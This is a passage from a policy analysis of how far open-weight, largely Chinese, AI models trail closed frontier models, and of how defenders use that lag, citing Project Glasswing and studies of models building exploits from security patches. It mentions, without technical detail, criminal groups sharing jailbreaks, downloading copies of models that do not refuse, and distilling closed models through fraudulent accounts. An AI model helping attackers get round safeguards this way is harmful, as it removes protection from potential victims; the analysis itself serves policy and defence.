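All examples in this table start from the central cyber lag of 5.5 months. The other inputs are invented to illustrate the method. All figures except q are in months.

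| Attacker | L | A | L + A | q | Average effective lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | 5.5 | +4 | 9.5 | 5% | 9.0 |
| Criminal group | 5.5 | +1 | 6.5 | 30% | 4.6 |
| State | 5.5 | −1 | 4.5 | 50% | 2.3 |

The novice wants to run the model privately on a gaming computer, so they have to wait for one that is small enough. The total of 9.5 months falls within Epoch's range of 6 to 12 months. A novice willing to use a hosted service might need only one extra month, which would cut the average to 6.2 months. Some novices would give up, and the analyst should count them separately because the safeguards prevent their attacks rather than delaying them.

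The criminal group rents a server, downloads a copy of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and connects it to the group's existing tools. The example allows a month for this and assumes a much higher q than for the novice, because a group can share a working jailbreak among its members and replace accounts the developer bans.

For the state, A is negative because a government may get a model before the public does. The Chinese government could ask a Chinese laboratory for early access, much as the US government asks American ones. q is the chance that the state can already do the same thing by other means, such as a jailbreak, a stolen model or its own experts. A state with excellent hackers might have a q close to 100% for most attacks, so the safeguards would barely delay it. A poor state with no AI industry would be more like the criminal group, but with a larger budget.

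These averages measure the delay from all of the closed model's safeguards, including those the developer would have kept without a rule. Only the delay from lowering q is due to the rule. If voluntary safeguards would let half of the criminal groups through and the rule reduces that to the 30% in the table, the rule delays another 20% of the groups by 6.5 months each, which adds 1.3 months to the average.

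## Whether the lag will hold over the life of a rule

A federal rule usually stays in force for years, but the lag estimate of four to eight months comes from models released in 2025 and 2026. An analyst who applies it to 2029 assumes that whatever keeps open-weight models about half a year behind will still do so then.

The published figures are also backward-looking. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) distinguishes the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level, from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. A new rule's benefit depends on the forward-looking gap, because the rule protects capabilities that open-weight models don't have yet. The two gaps are equal if both sides improve at the same steady pace, but they can differ widely when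 the leader has just jumped ahead. In July 2026, scaling01 compared Kimi K3 with the American models nearest to it on the ECI and put the backward-looking gap at 4.4 to 5.3 months. Trend lines fitted to each country's best models gave a similar backward-looking gap of about six months, but implied that Chinese models would take 11 months from Mythos Preview's release to match it.

### Computing power

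Developers need computing power both to train models and to run the experiments that improve them. To gauge China's shortage, Epoch AI studied one of the country's largest AI data centers, Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate how much heat each building's cooling equipment could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could draw. They used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips filled the buildings. The working buildings hold the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips (90% confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000), or about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

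However, Horinger is a poor guide to what Chinese laboratories can use, because they also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) estimates this rented capacity at about a million H100-equivalents in 2026, twelve times Horinger's total, and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast was published in October, before a Commerce Department rule took effect on 19 November. The rule requires data center operators in Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, to get a US license to run advanced chips for Chinese customers. Existing sites have 90 days to get one. Moonshot got the vast majority of its Nvidia computing power from outside China, according to Parekh's *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Information.

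Moonshot expects that losing all its overseas computing would lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Suppose each new model is three months behind the frontier when its weights come out, and no other laboratory publishes a better one before the next release. With six months between releases, the lag rises from three months to nine and averages six. With a year between releases, it rises from three months to fifteen and averages nine, even though each new model is as close to the frontier at release as before.

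A rough formula connects computing power to time. If followers have 1/r of the leaders' computing power, and the leaders' effective computing power (counting better methods as well as more chips) multiplies by g each year, then the followers are

log r / log g

years behind. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as Z.ai and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If g were also ten (an invented figure), a tenfold shortage would put the followers a year behind. Their actual lag is about six months, so they would have to be getting roughly three times as much as the leaders from each unit of computing power. On the same assumptions, halving their computing power would add 3.6 months.

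Chinese chipmakers are unlikely to end the shortage soon. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Nvidia produces about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI. US export policy could ease the shortage faster. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. The lag therefore depends partly on export decisions that a later administration could reverse.

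### Distillation

Followers can get more from their chips through distillation, which means sending many questions to a stronger model and training their own model on the answers. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that the term strictly refers to a technique that requires information closed services don't give customers. The looser meaning is now standard.

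In February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Next Web. In a White House memorandum on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). Anthropic later accused Alibaba as well. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026) puts the total at more than 44.8 million exchanges and stresses that these are the company's allegations.

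The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a laboratory gained. Anthropic attributed 28.8 million to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek. If volume determined quality, Alibaba or MiniMax should have built the best Chinese model, but Moonshot did. (The counts cover different periods, and Anthropic may have missed some accounts.)

Epoch AI estimated how much distillation helps from cases where the details are public. When DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen models on R1's answers, the savings in computing power were several-fold on a science test and far larger on a mathematics test, which suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the task. Olmo 3, from another developer, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, though distillation was only part of its training method. Epoch tentatively concludes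 that distillation probably shrinks a tenfold gap in computing power several-fold but doesn't close it. That is close to the threefold advantage in the example above.

Others think distillation matters less. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, agrees that a stronger model's answers are a good starting point for teaching a model to reason, but says they are far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Much of the rest of that progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, doubts that Chinese laboratories use the strongest closed models as teachers during reinforcement learning, because it would cost too much and help too little.

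Some evidence also suggests that a distilled model can surpass its teacher. Kratsios wrote that distilled models only appear to match the original on select benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, tested this on ten private hacking scenarios, so the models could not have memorized the answers. GLM-5.1, which Z.ai allegedly distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, did better than Opus 4.6. Z.ai must therefore have added something of its own, unless the allegation is false, in which case distillation from Opus 4.6 can't explain the result.

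The closest thing to an experiment on how distillation affects the lag began in September 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic started policing distillation much more aggressively. Parekh reports that, according to Chinese researchers, the companies' newest models put a statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. Z.ai missed its planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because of these safeguards, one person familiar with the matter told The Business Times. Researchers at DeepSeek estimated internally that a complete end to distillation could widen the gap with American models to nine months, from three to six. They know the methods better than outside commentators do, but their estimate is third-hand and nobody has published the reasoning behind it.

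Moonshot nevertheless released K3.1 Pro on 4 November with a lag of only 64 days, though Moonshot may have collected the training data before the crackdown. Distillation probably accounts for some of the catch-up, but not most of it. One reasonable estimate is that ending distillation completely would add zero to six months to the lag, with a central guess of about three.

### Published research

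Followers also learn from papers, from researchers who change jobs, and from knowing that something is possible. According to Epoch AI, academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, even though DeepMind had published limited information. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1.

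The gap moves in cycles, as Cloutier and colleagues describe. One laboratory finds a new method and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and close the gap. A measurement taken late in a cycle will therefore understate the lag after the next breakthrough. SCSP, using approximate ECI scores, shows the American lead over China falling from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then growing to about 9 by November 2025.

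Copying also takes time, because even a lab that understood a new model on the day of its release would have to train its own. Epoch AI uses a three-month training run as an example. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 only 64 days after Fable 5.1 came out, so Moonshot almost certainly began work before then. Restricting what rivals can learn from a released model cannot remove what they already knew or discovered themselves. The leading labs can also learn from their rivals by reading Chinese papers and examining open-weight models.

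### AI that speeds up AI research

A leading laboratory can use its best model to improve the next one, and it can run far more copies than its rivals. In April, Epoch AI called the gains from this "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but expected that to change within a few years, possibly widening the gap even if the difference in computing power stayed the same.

The evidence has become stronger since then. In September, JS Denain of Epoch AI told Lambert (2026) in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* that the laboratories' published data were not strong evidence of imminent self-sustaining acceleration. He was struck, however, that OpenAI researchers' spending on the company's coding agent was doubling every month. In November, METR used internal data in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* to estimate that Anthropic's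 models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

Chinese laboratories also benefit. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes chips run efficiently. That ability is clearly useful to researchers who are short of chips. Whether the lag grows depends on which side speeds up more.

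If closed and open-weight models speed up equally, a constant lag in months means a growing gap in capability. Suppose closed models gain 15 ECI points a year and open-weight models follow six months behind, a gap of 7.5 points. Epoch's rule of thumb is that 5 points correspond to a doubling of task length, so closed models can handle tasks almost three times as long as open-weight models can. If both then double their pace and the lag stays at six months, the gap becomes 15 points and closed models can handle tasks eight times as long. Safeguards on closed models would still delay attackers' access to each dangerous capability by six months. But more such capabilities would appear each year, and at any given time the closed models would be much more dangerous than anything an attacker could download.

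The lag grows if only the closed models speed up. If the gap starts at the same 7.5 points and closed models gain 30 points in a year while open-weight models gain 15, the gap widens to 22.5 points. Closed models would have reached the open-weight level nine months earlier, but open-weight models would need another 18 months to reach the current closed level if they kept gaining 15 points a year. An agency that used the nine-month figure would count only half the delay.

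### The decision to publish

The lag ends only when someone publishes the weights, and companies change their minds about whether to publish. Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success with R1. Alibaba has moved toward closed models, and so has Meta, whose chief executive called open source "the path forward" in a 2024 essay, as Epoch AI recounts. By April 2026, Meta reportedly planned to keep its next model closed at first and eventually publish versions of it.

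Financial pressure could push Chinese laboratories toward closed releases. A company that publishes its weights lets other firms host the model and compete with its own service, as nine did with GLM-5.2 within a day. That competition is easier to accept when models are cheap to build, but the American restrictions could make them more expensive. GLM-5.5 will have about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.2, and Moonshot has already dropped a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia, according to Parekh. But a laboratory with too few chips to serve many customers loses less by letting others host its model, and free weights are good advertising.

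The Chinese government could also intervene. On 16 October 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. These terms suggest that Beijing wants Chinese open-weight models to keep spreading. But a new model isn't public until its developer releases it, so the first release might need a license. Officials could then block the release of a particular model, such as one they thought too useful to foreign hackers.

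If Chinese laboratories stopped publishing, American ones might continue. Amazon's Ergo was the leading American open-weight model on 3 December, about three months behind K3.1 Pro on Raschka's measure. Ergo's own lag at release was 175 days, which is a rough guide to the lag without new Chinese releases. K3.1 Pro would still be available, so only capabilities beyond its level would arrive later.

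### How a rule changes the lag it relies on

All of these forces would operate without a rule, but a rule could strengthen or weaken some of them. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that anyone considering slowing American laboratories should ask what the gap would be after the slowdown. In their view, the answer depends on how much Chinese capability is homegrown and how much derives from American models, chips and data.

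Suppose a developer would release a closed model on 1 March and a Chinese laboratory would match it with an open-weight model on 1 September. A 30-day government review before each closed release would move the first date to 31 March. If the Chinese laboratory works independently, it still publishes on 1 September, so the measured lag falls by a month but the capability becomes available without safeguards no later than before. If the laboratory needs the closed model's answers for training, its release might slip to 1 October, and the review would delay that availability by a month. The review's value therefore depends partly on how much Chinese laboratories rely on distillation, which is disputed. scaling01 suspected that delays had already shortened the measured lag, because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models amid legal uncertainty when Kimi K3 appeared.

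Requirements that limit who can use a model would tend to lengthen the lag. A rule that made developers verify customers' identities would make fraudulent accounts harder to open. Safeguards that make models refuse hacking requests also deprive rivals of answers about hacking, and scaling01 suggested that this might explain why GLM-5.2 was weaker in cyber than in ordinary coding. But a month later, Z.ai greatly improved the model's hacking ability with GLM-5.3 despite the refusals, which is a reason not to rely on them to lengthen the lag.

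A rule could also shorten the lag by reducing the money that pays for the lead. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Willison (2026) quotes, argued in June that developers earn back much of a frontier model's cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and prices fall. Each week of delay reduces the revenue from that period. He added that companies are building $100 billion data centers to serve a global market and would not build them for a hundred approved customers.

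His argument is strongest against open-ended restrictions like those of June. If a model earned its premium evenly over six months, and open-weight competition ended that period on a fixed date, a 30-day review would cost about a sixth of the premium. That is a substantial loss, particularly as OpenAI and Anthropic have recently released a model every 51 days on average, according to Cloutier and colleagues. But a review that applied to every American developer would also delay each developer's closed American rivals, which would protect some of its revenue. Investors also pay for much of the computing. An analyst should include a smaller lead as a possible effect of long or unpredictable delays, but has little basis for assuming a shorter lag because of a brief review with a fixed deadline.

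### A forecast that came due

A simpler way to forecast the lag is to fit a line to past lags and extend it, as Dborin (2026) did in June in *Prediction* with Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. The gap between open-weight and closed models had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and the line of best fit reached zero on about 3 December 2026.

Dborin doubted the result and repeated the analysis on 18 of Artificial Analysis' benchmarks. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but on most of the other benchmarks it had grown moderately. The average across all 18 had barely changed, at just under five months.

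On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on the related Progress Index, and the Intelligence Index still showed a gap of 11 or 12 points the next day, so the line's prediction was wrong. The flat average was also nearly two months too high for 3 December, but it was close to the 145-day average on Raschka's measure between the releases of Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro.

Other trend lines have done no better. In July, scaling01 used the same Intelligence Index to project that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027, a year after Dborin's date. The dates differ partly because scaling01 fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores, while Dborin fitted a straight line to the lags. Using the ECI, scaling01 projected no crossover but expected Moonshot to match Mythos Preview in late December 2026. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5 on Raschka's measure on 4 November, and scaling01 had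 rated Fable 5 almost level with Mythos Preview. The scales differ, but scaling01 seems to have expected Moonshot to catch up too late, the opposite of Dborin's error.

Expert judgment held up somewhat better. In May, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) cited Kimi K3, released ten weeks later, as a sign of how quickly such a lead can shrink, but K3 turned out to be weak in those capabilities. GLM-5.3 was a better test of Amodei's estimate. According to Anthropic, it matched Mythos Preview after 4.7 months, but according to Epoch, it still had not done so after 6.5 months.

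### Scenarios instead of a trend line

An analyst should therefore use a few scenarios, each with its own lag, and change their weights over the life of the rule. Past lags give some idea of the range. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14.

| Scenario | What would cause it | Lag for new capabilities | Early signs |
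|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower | The US relaxes chip controls, or long reviews hold back closed models | 2 months | Open-weight models match closed ones on private tests soon after release |
| Steady | Computing power and copying continue much as in 2026 | 6 months | Chinese laboratories keep releasing flagships about every six months |
| Wider | Chip and distillation curbs hold, and AI speeds up the leaders' research more | 12 months | GLM-5.5 and Moonshot's next flagship slip well into 2027 |
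| Chinese weights stay closed | Laboratories need the revenue, or Beijing refuses licenses | 9 months, or longer if American companies also stop publishing | Chinese laboratories sell new flagships without releasing the weights |

The nine months in the last row assumes that American open-weight models are about six months behind at release and appear every six months.

For 2027, the wider scenario should get more weight than the narrower one, because the November chip rule and the crackdown on distillation both tend to widen the lag. Weights of 15%, 45%, 30% and 10%, in the order of the table, would give an average lag of 7.5 months. These weights are judgments, and those for later years should be more even, since a new administration could lift the chip controls and Chinese chipmakers will have had time to improve. The analyst should calculate the rule's benefit in each scenario before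 averaging, because a 12-month lag may not bring exactly twice the benefit of a six-month lag.

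## What defenders can do with the time

Doubling the lag from six months to 12 may more than double its value or less than double it, partly because of what defenders do in the meantime. A rule's lasting benefit depends on how the lag compares with the time defenders need to adapt, which ranges from about two weeks for a typical software repair to years for replacing a country's encryption.

### Adaptation buffers

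Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can still prepare. She offers it as an alternative to indefinitely preventing dangerous models from spreading, which she thinks would require increasingly invasive controls as the cost of reproducing a given capability fell. AISI similarly describes the cyber lag as time for defenders to act before today's frontier capabilities become available without the same safeguards.

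On Toner's account, the buffer begins once someone can clearly forecast the capability, which may be before any closed model goes on sale. Better forecasting therefore lengthens the buffer, as does a later open-weight release. For example, Anthropic was running an early version of Mythos Preview internally 42 days before it announced the model. Warning defenders that day would have given them six more weeks without delaying anyone's release. Toner thought the buffer for biology had already begun when she wrote, because OpenAI had said its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats.

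*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) shows where preparation can help by describing a series of steps in which a developer builds a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Testing requirements and access controls act on the first two steps. Adaptation takes those two as given and acts on the other three.

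Bernardi and colleagues' running example is a criminal who uses a model to write deceptive emails to a company's staff. The company can make the attempt harder by keeping staff contact details private, which they call avoidance. It can defend itself by training staff to recognize such emails and letting very few people open sensitive files. If the criminal gets in anyway, false documents planted on the servers make the stolen files less useful, which is a form of remedy. For attacks on critical infrastructure, their remedies include spare capacity and plans for rapid repair.

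Much of what defenders can do with the time goes beyond patching software. A patch fixes one flaw, but a hospital with good backups can recover even from an attack that uses a flaw nobody knew about. The public evidence from 2026 is mostly about patches, which are easier to count than backups and spare capacity.

### Objections

Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, or the necessary changes too hard, to prevent attacks that do huge damage. She is most pessimistic about what happens if several new threats arrive within a few years of each other. She also notes that someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. This might happen through further training, which is how Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2's base model.

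Defenders also have to search for vulnerabilities again whenever closed models improve sharply. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). That was more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Fixing everything the older model could find would still have left most of the vulnerabilities that the newer one found. Repairs made during one lag therefore may not protect against the next model.

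Other critics think that delaying access is a distraction. A column in Lawfare, a national security publication, argues that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model as strong as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. It calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and calls for less emphasis on guardrails and export bans. Saxe also opposes centering policy on denying access to frontier models. These critics are probably right that such models will eventually be widely available. But the column also says that tightening security across government and business will be "a heavy lift", which is a reason to want more time for it. The objection is stronger if delaying access and tightening security compete for the same officials and money, or if companies put off security repairs because they expect the delay to protect them.

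### Project Glasswing

The best test of these ideas so far began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced Mythos Preview and said it would give the model to defenders instead of selling it generally. The program, Project Glasswing, included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase. Anthropic said Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. About 50 organizations took part at first, and Anthropic added about 150 more on 2 June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

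The partners found flaws quickly. By 22 May, they had found more than 10,000 that they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects.

Repair was much slower, at least in open-source software. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75. Many maintainers are volunteers. Several told Anthropic they were overloaded, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities in 680 projects, and maintainers had released fixes for 629 of them, or about 12% (Anthropic, 2026).

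| Date in 2026 | Days since the announcement | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing |
| 22 May | 45 | Partners have found over 10,000 serious flaws; maintainers have fixed 75 of 530 serious open-source flaws reported |
| 2 June | 56 | Anthropic adds about 150 organizations |
| About 28 August | 143 | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's weights |
| 2 November | 209 | Maintainers have fixed 629 of 5,087 open-source flaws reported |

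The most important number is how many flaws defenders had fixed when GLM-5.3's weights came out. The nearest count is in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, a security company that has tracked the project critically. On 8 September, VulnCheck found 202 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. This is probably too low, because the ledger showed only 217 fixes on 2 November, when Anthropic's total was 629. The true figure for late August was therefore probably between 200 and 629. If GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview, though Epoch AI's index suggests it didn't, attackers got that capability while thousands of flaws found by Claude models were still unfixed.

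VulnCheck is too harsh when it compares 217 fixes with 37,966 findings and calls the result a "staggering failure". Most of those findings are candidates that nobody has yet checked or reported, so maintainers have had no chance to fix them. Many of the reports also appear to have been recent, since VulnCheck's figures show the ledger growing from 2,736 entries to 7,349 between 8 September and 2 November. Maintainers usually have 90 days before the finder may publish the details.

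VulnCheck's other criticisms are stronger. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and judged six to be low severity. VulnCheck also counted about 1,650 duplicates. These reports were wasted, but they may be good news for users if the other finder was a defender. Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published Anthropic vulnerabilities that VulnCheck tracks. This could mean that the flaws were fixed in time, or that few of them were useful to criminals.

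Even so, maintainers are fixing flaws too slowly. If all 629 fixes came in the seven months after the announcement, maintainers fixed about 90 flaws a month, and at that rate the remaining 4,458 would take more than four years. The backlog should clear sooner than that, since some reports are wrong and many are recent, but another month or two of lag would not have cleared it. A serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, which is as long as Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights.

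Organizations that repaired their own code did better. Companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker, publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to their not having to go through volunteer maintainers. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). These figures mix small problems with large ones, but they suggest that money and staff can matter more than the length of the lag.

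### From a fix to an installed update

A patch protects people only after they install it. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed with Mozilla that the technology favors defenders, provided they can write patches and get them to users quickly. Anthropic's total of 629 is the number of fixes that maintainers have released, and the company warns that users may not have installed them widely. Its May update did not include installation figures or how many of the 10,000 flaws found by partners had been fixed.

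One of the repaired flaws was in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. It would have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. Each device maker still has to put the fixed version into its products and persuade owners to update. A device that no longer receives updates will keep the flaw, so a delay only postpones the danger unless the owner replaces the device in that time.

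Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was. Attackers used to need considerable time and expertise to turn that information into an exploit. Anthropic cites a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant in which 16 of 25 already-patched flaws took a month or more to exploit. Mythos Preview built eight working exploits on its own across 18 recent Firefox patches.

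Epoch AI's October study, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), found that an open-weight model could do this too. The researchers tested GLM-5.3 on fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to ordinary users, and no company hosting the model stopped them. The model produced a working attack on each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 of computing per version. It had up to 48 hours, and its fastest success took 12.

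The study has limits. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, much of it on preparation, so a beginner with $1,000 could not simply have repeated it. Similar attempts on Google Chrome cost about the same in total and failed. The team also reported an unpublished flaw to Mozilla, whose fix on 27 October made later attacks of this kind harder.

The result still affects when an analyst should consider adaptation complete. Firefox and Chrome now update every week. If a fix becomes public just after one update and reaches users in the next, an attacker who needs two days to build an exploit has about five days to use it. Before April, few attackers could have worked that fast. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and delivering them to users sooner. Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several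 months after a fix to protect people who are slow to update, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. That precaution helps less if a model can work out the flaw from the fix.

### What a voluntary program shows about a rule

Anthropic ran Glasswing voluntarily, so its benefits belong in the baseline. A rule requiring the same head start would have led to more repairs only if the developer would otherwise have sold the model to everyone on the first day. OpenAI has a similar early-access program, Daybreak, so the analyst cannot assume that only Anthropic was willing to do this.

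The program shows that a developer can give defenders a head start of nearly five months, and that they will find thousands of flaws in that time. It cannot show how many attacks the head start prevented, because there is no comparable group of companies that went without it. A program run by the government might not work as well, because Anthropic chose large, motivated partners, many with excellent security teams. A rule might reach small utilities and hospitals that Glasswing did not, but they would probably repair their systems more slowly.

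### Replacing encryption

OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) announced on 5 December that tests of their unreleased models had separately exposed flaws in cryptographic methods that help keep the internet secure. The flaws are mathematical, so organizations have to replace the affected algorithms rather than correct a few lines of code.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, has already published replacement "post-quantum" standards, which are intended to withstand quantum computers. The two companies say the new weaknesses do not affect these standards, which rest on different mathematics. On 2 December, after the companies reported their findings, the government called for a faster move to the new standards. Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum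 cryptography* (2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to complete their own switch several years from now and have brought it forward to the first half of 2027. Even on this hurried schedule, two rich companies with expert staff may need almost seven months from the announcement. Their critical systems should be ready earlier, but the companies had also known about the weaknesses for some time beforehand. A bank or water utility that depends on old equipment and several suppliers will probably take years.

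The two companies say there is no immediate threat to the public. If there were, the switch would not fully remove it. An attacker who has recorded encrypted messages can keep them and decrypt them once a method becomes available, so new algorithms protect only what people send after the change. (This applies only if the affected algorithms include ones used for secrecy, and the companies did not name them.)

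The model lag is also a poor guide to how long defenders have. Someone who learned how to exploit the weakness might not need an advanced model to do it, so a leak could end the delay at once. Another laboratory could also find the weakness, and the companies acknowledge that American laboratories are not the only ones. Announcing the discovery gives defenders a reason to hurry, but it also tells rivals that there is something to find. A rule could require developers to report such discoveries to the government, but it would not speed up the switch by itself.

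### Biological defenses

Toner's suggested preparations for biological attacks include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, building better systems for detecting outbreaks and developing treatments that work against many pathogens. She gives no timescales and says she is not an expert in the field, so the times in this part of the comparison are rough.

Companies that make DNA to order can screen each order by checking whether it contains part of a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. This is avoidance in Bernardi and colleagues' terms, because it denies the attacker a necessary material. A company that already screens could tighten its checks within months. But an attacker needs only one supplier that does not screen, so protection depends on how many suppliers take part, in the United States and abroad. Getting nearly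 all of them to screen would probably take more than a year and would require new rules in several countries.

Vaccines take longer. British and American regulators authorized their first Covid-19 vaccines in December 2020, about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, and most people waited longer for a dose. Developers also have to know the pathogen before they can make a vaccine, so defenders cannot use a six-month lag to make one against a virus that an attacker has not yet made. They could use the time to buy masks, expand monitoring or add spare manufacturing capacity, which would shorten the response later.

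### Comparing the lag with the time needed

A simple model shows why the comparison matters so much. Suppose defenders need T months to finish adapting and work steadily from the day the closed model appears. Attackers get the capability without safeguards L months after that day. If the harm each month is proportional to the work still undone, the share of the total harm that remains, compared with a world in which attackers had the capability from the start, is

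(1 − L/T)²

for any L shorter than T. With a six-month lag, nothing remains if adaptation takes six months, 25% remains if it takes a year, and 81% remains if it takes five years.

The term is squared because the delay covers the early months, when defenders have done the least. If defenders need a year to adapt, a six-month lag avoids three-quarters of the harm. The model overstates the benefit where defenders start late, and it leaves out new flaws and systems that nobody will repair. It also counts the whole lag as an effect of the rule, though part of it would exist anyway.

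| Adaptation | Time needed | Lag from earlier sections | What remains exposed when the lag ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies repairing their own software | Weeks to a few months | 4 to 7 months | Flaws not yet found; users who have not updated |
| Open-source software and the devices that contain it | Months to years, or never for old devices | 4 to 7 months | Most of the reported flaws, on Glasswing's record |
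| Replacing encryption | About seven months for Anthropic and OpenAI; probably years for many others | 4 to 8 months, as a placeholder | Most organizations; messages already recorded |
| Screening DNA orders | Months for one company; probably over a year for nearly all suppliers | 0 to 12 months | Orders placed with suppliers that do not screen |
| Vaccines | About 11 months for Covid-19, after the virus was known | 0 to 12 months | Almost everyone, until doses arrive |

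Only the first row has an adaptation time well below the lag. An analyst can reasonably claim a large lasting benefit there, provided that the companies concerned have access to the closed model and use it. In the other rows, the delay mostly prevents harm during the months it lasts, plus a smaller amount afterward through whatever defenders have finished by then. That smaller benefit may still be worthwhile. If a tenth of the country's water systems replace their encryption in six months, attackers have fewer targets, and operators can start with the systems that serve the most people.

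### Whether open-weight models help defenders more

Supporters of open-weight models argue that releasing the weights itself helps defenders. *When guardrails go wrong* says that openness makes technology safer in the end and cites the July attack on Hugging Face as a case where open models made defense easier. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic criticize GLM-5.3's weak safeguards but accept that its capabilities can help people secure their systems.

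The argument has merit because a defender can run an open-weight model on private hardware without sending confidential code to another company. The model will not refuse legitimate requests that look like attacks, and the government cannot switch it off the way it switched off Anthropic's models in June. About 200 organizations had been invited into Glasswing by early June, but anyone with enough hardware can use GLM-5.3.

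However, Glasswing suggests that defenders are short of people to check and repair flaws. Another model that finds flaws will add to the backlog unless it also writes good patches or helps maintainers sort the reports. Defenders could already buy access to capable closed models, as the 2,100 repairs made with Opus 4.7 show. Open-weight models therefore help most where closed developers exclude defenders or block their requests with safeguards.

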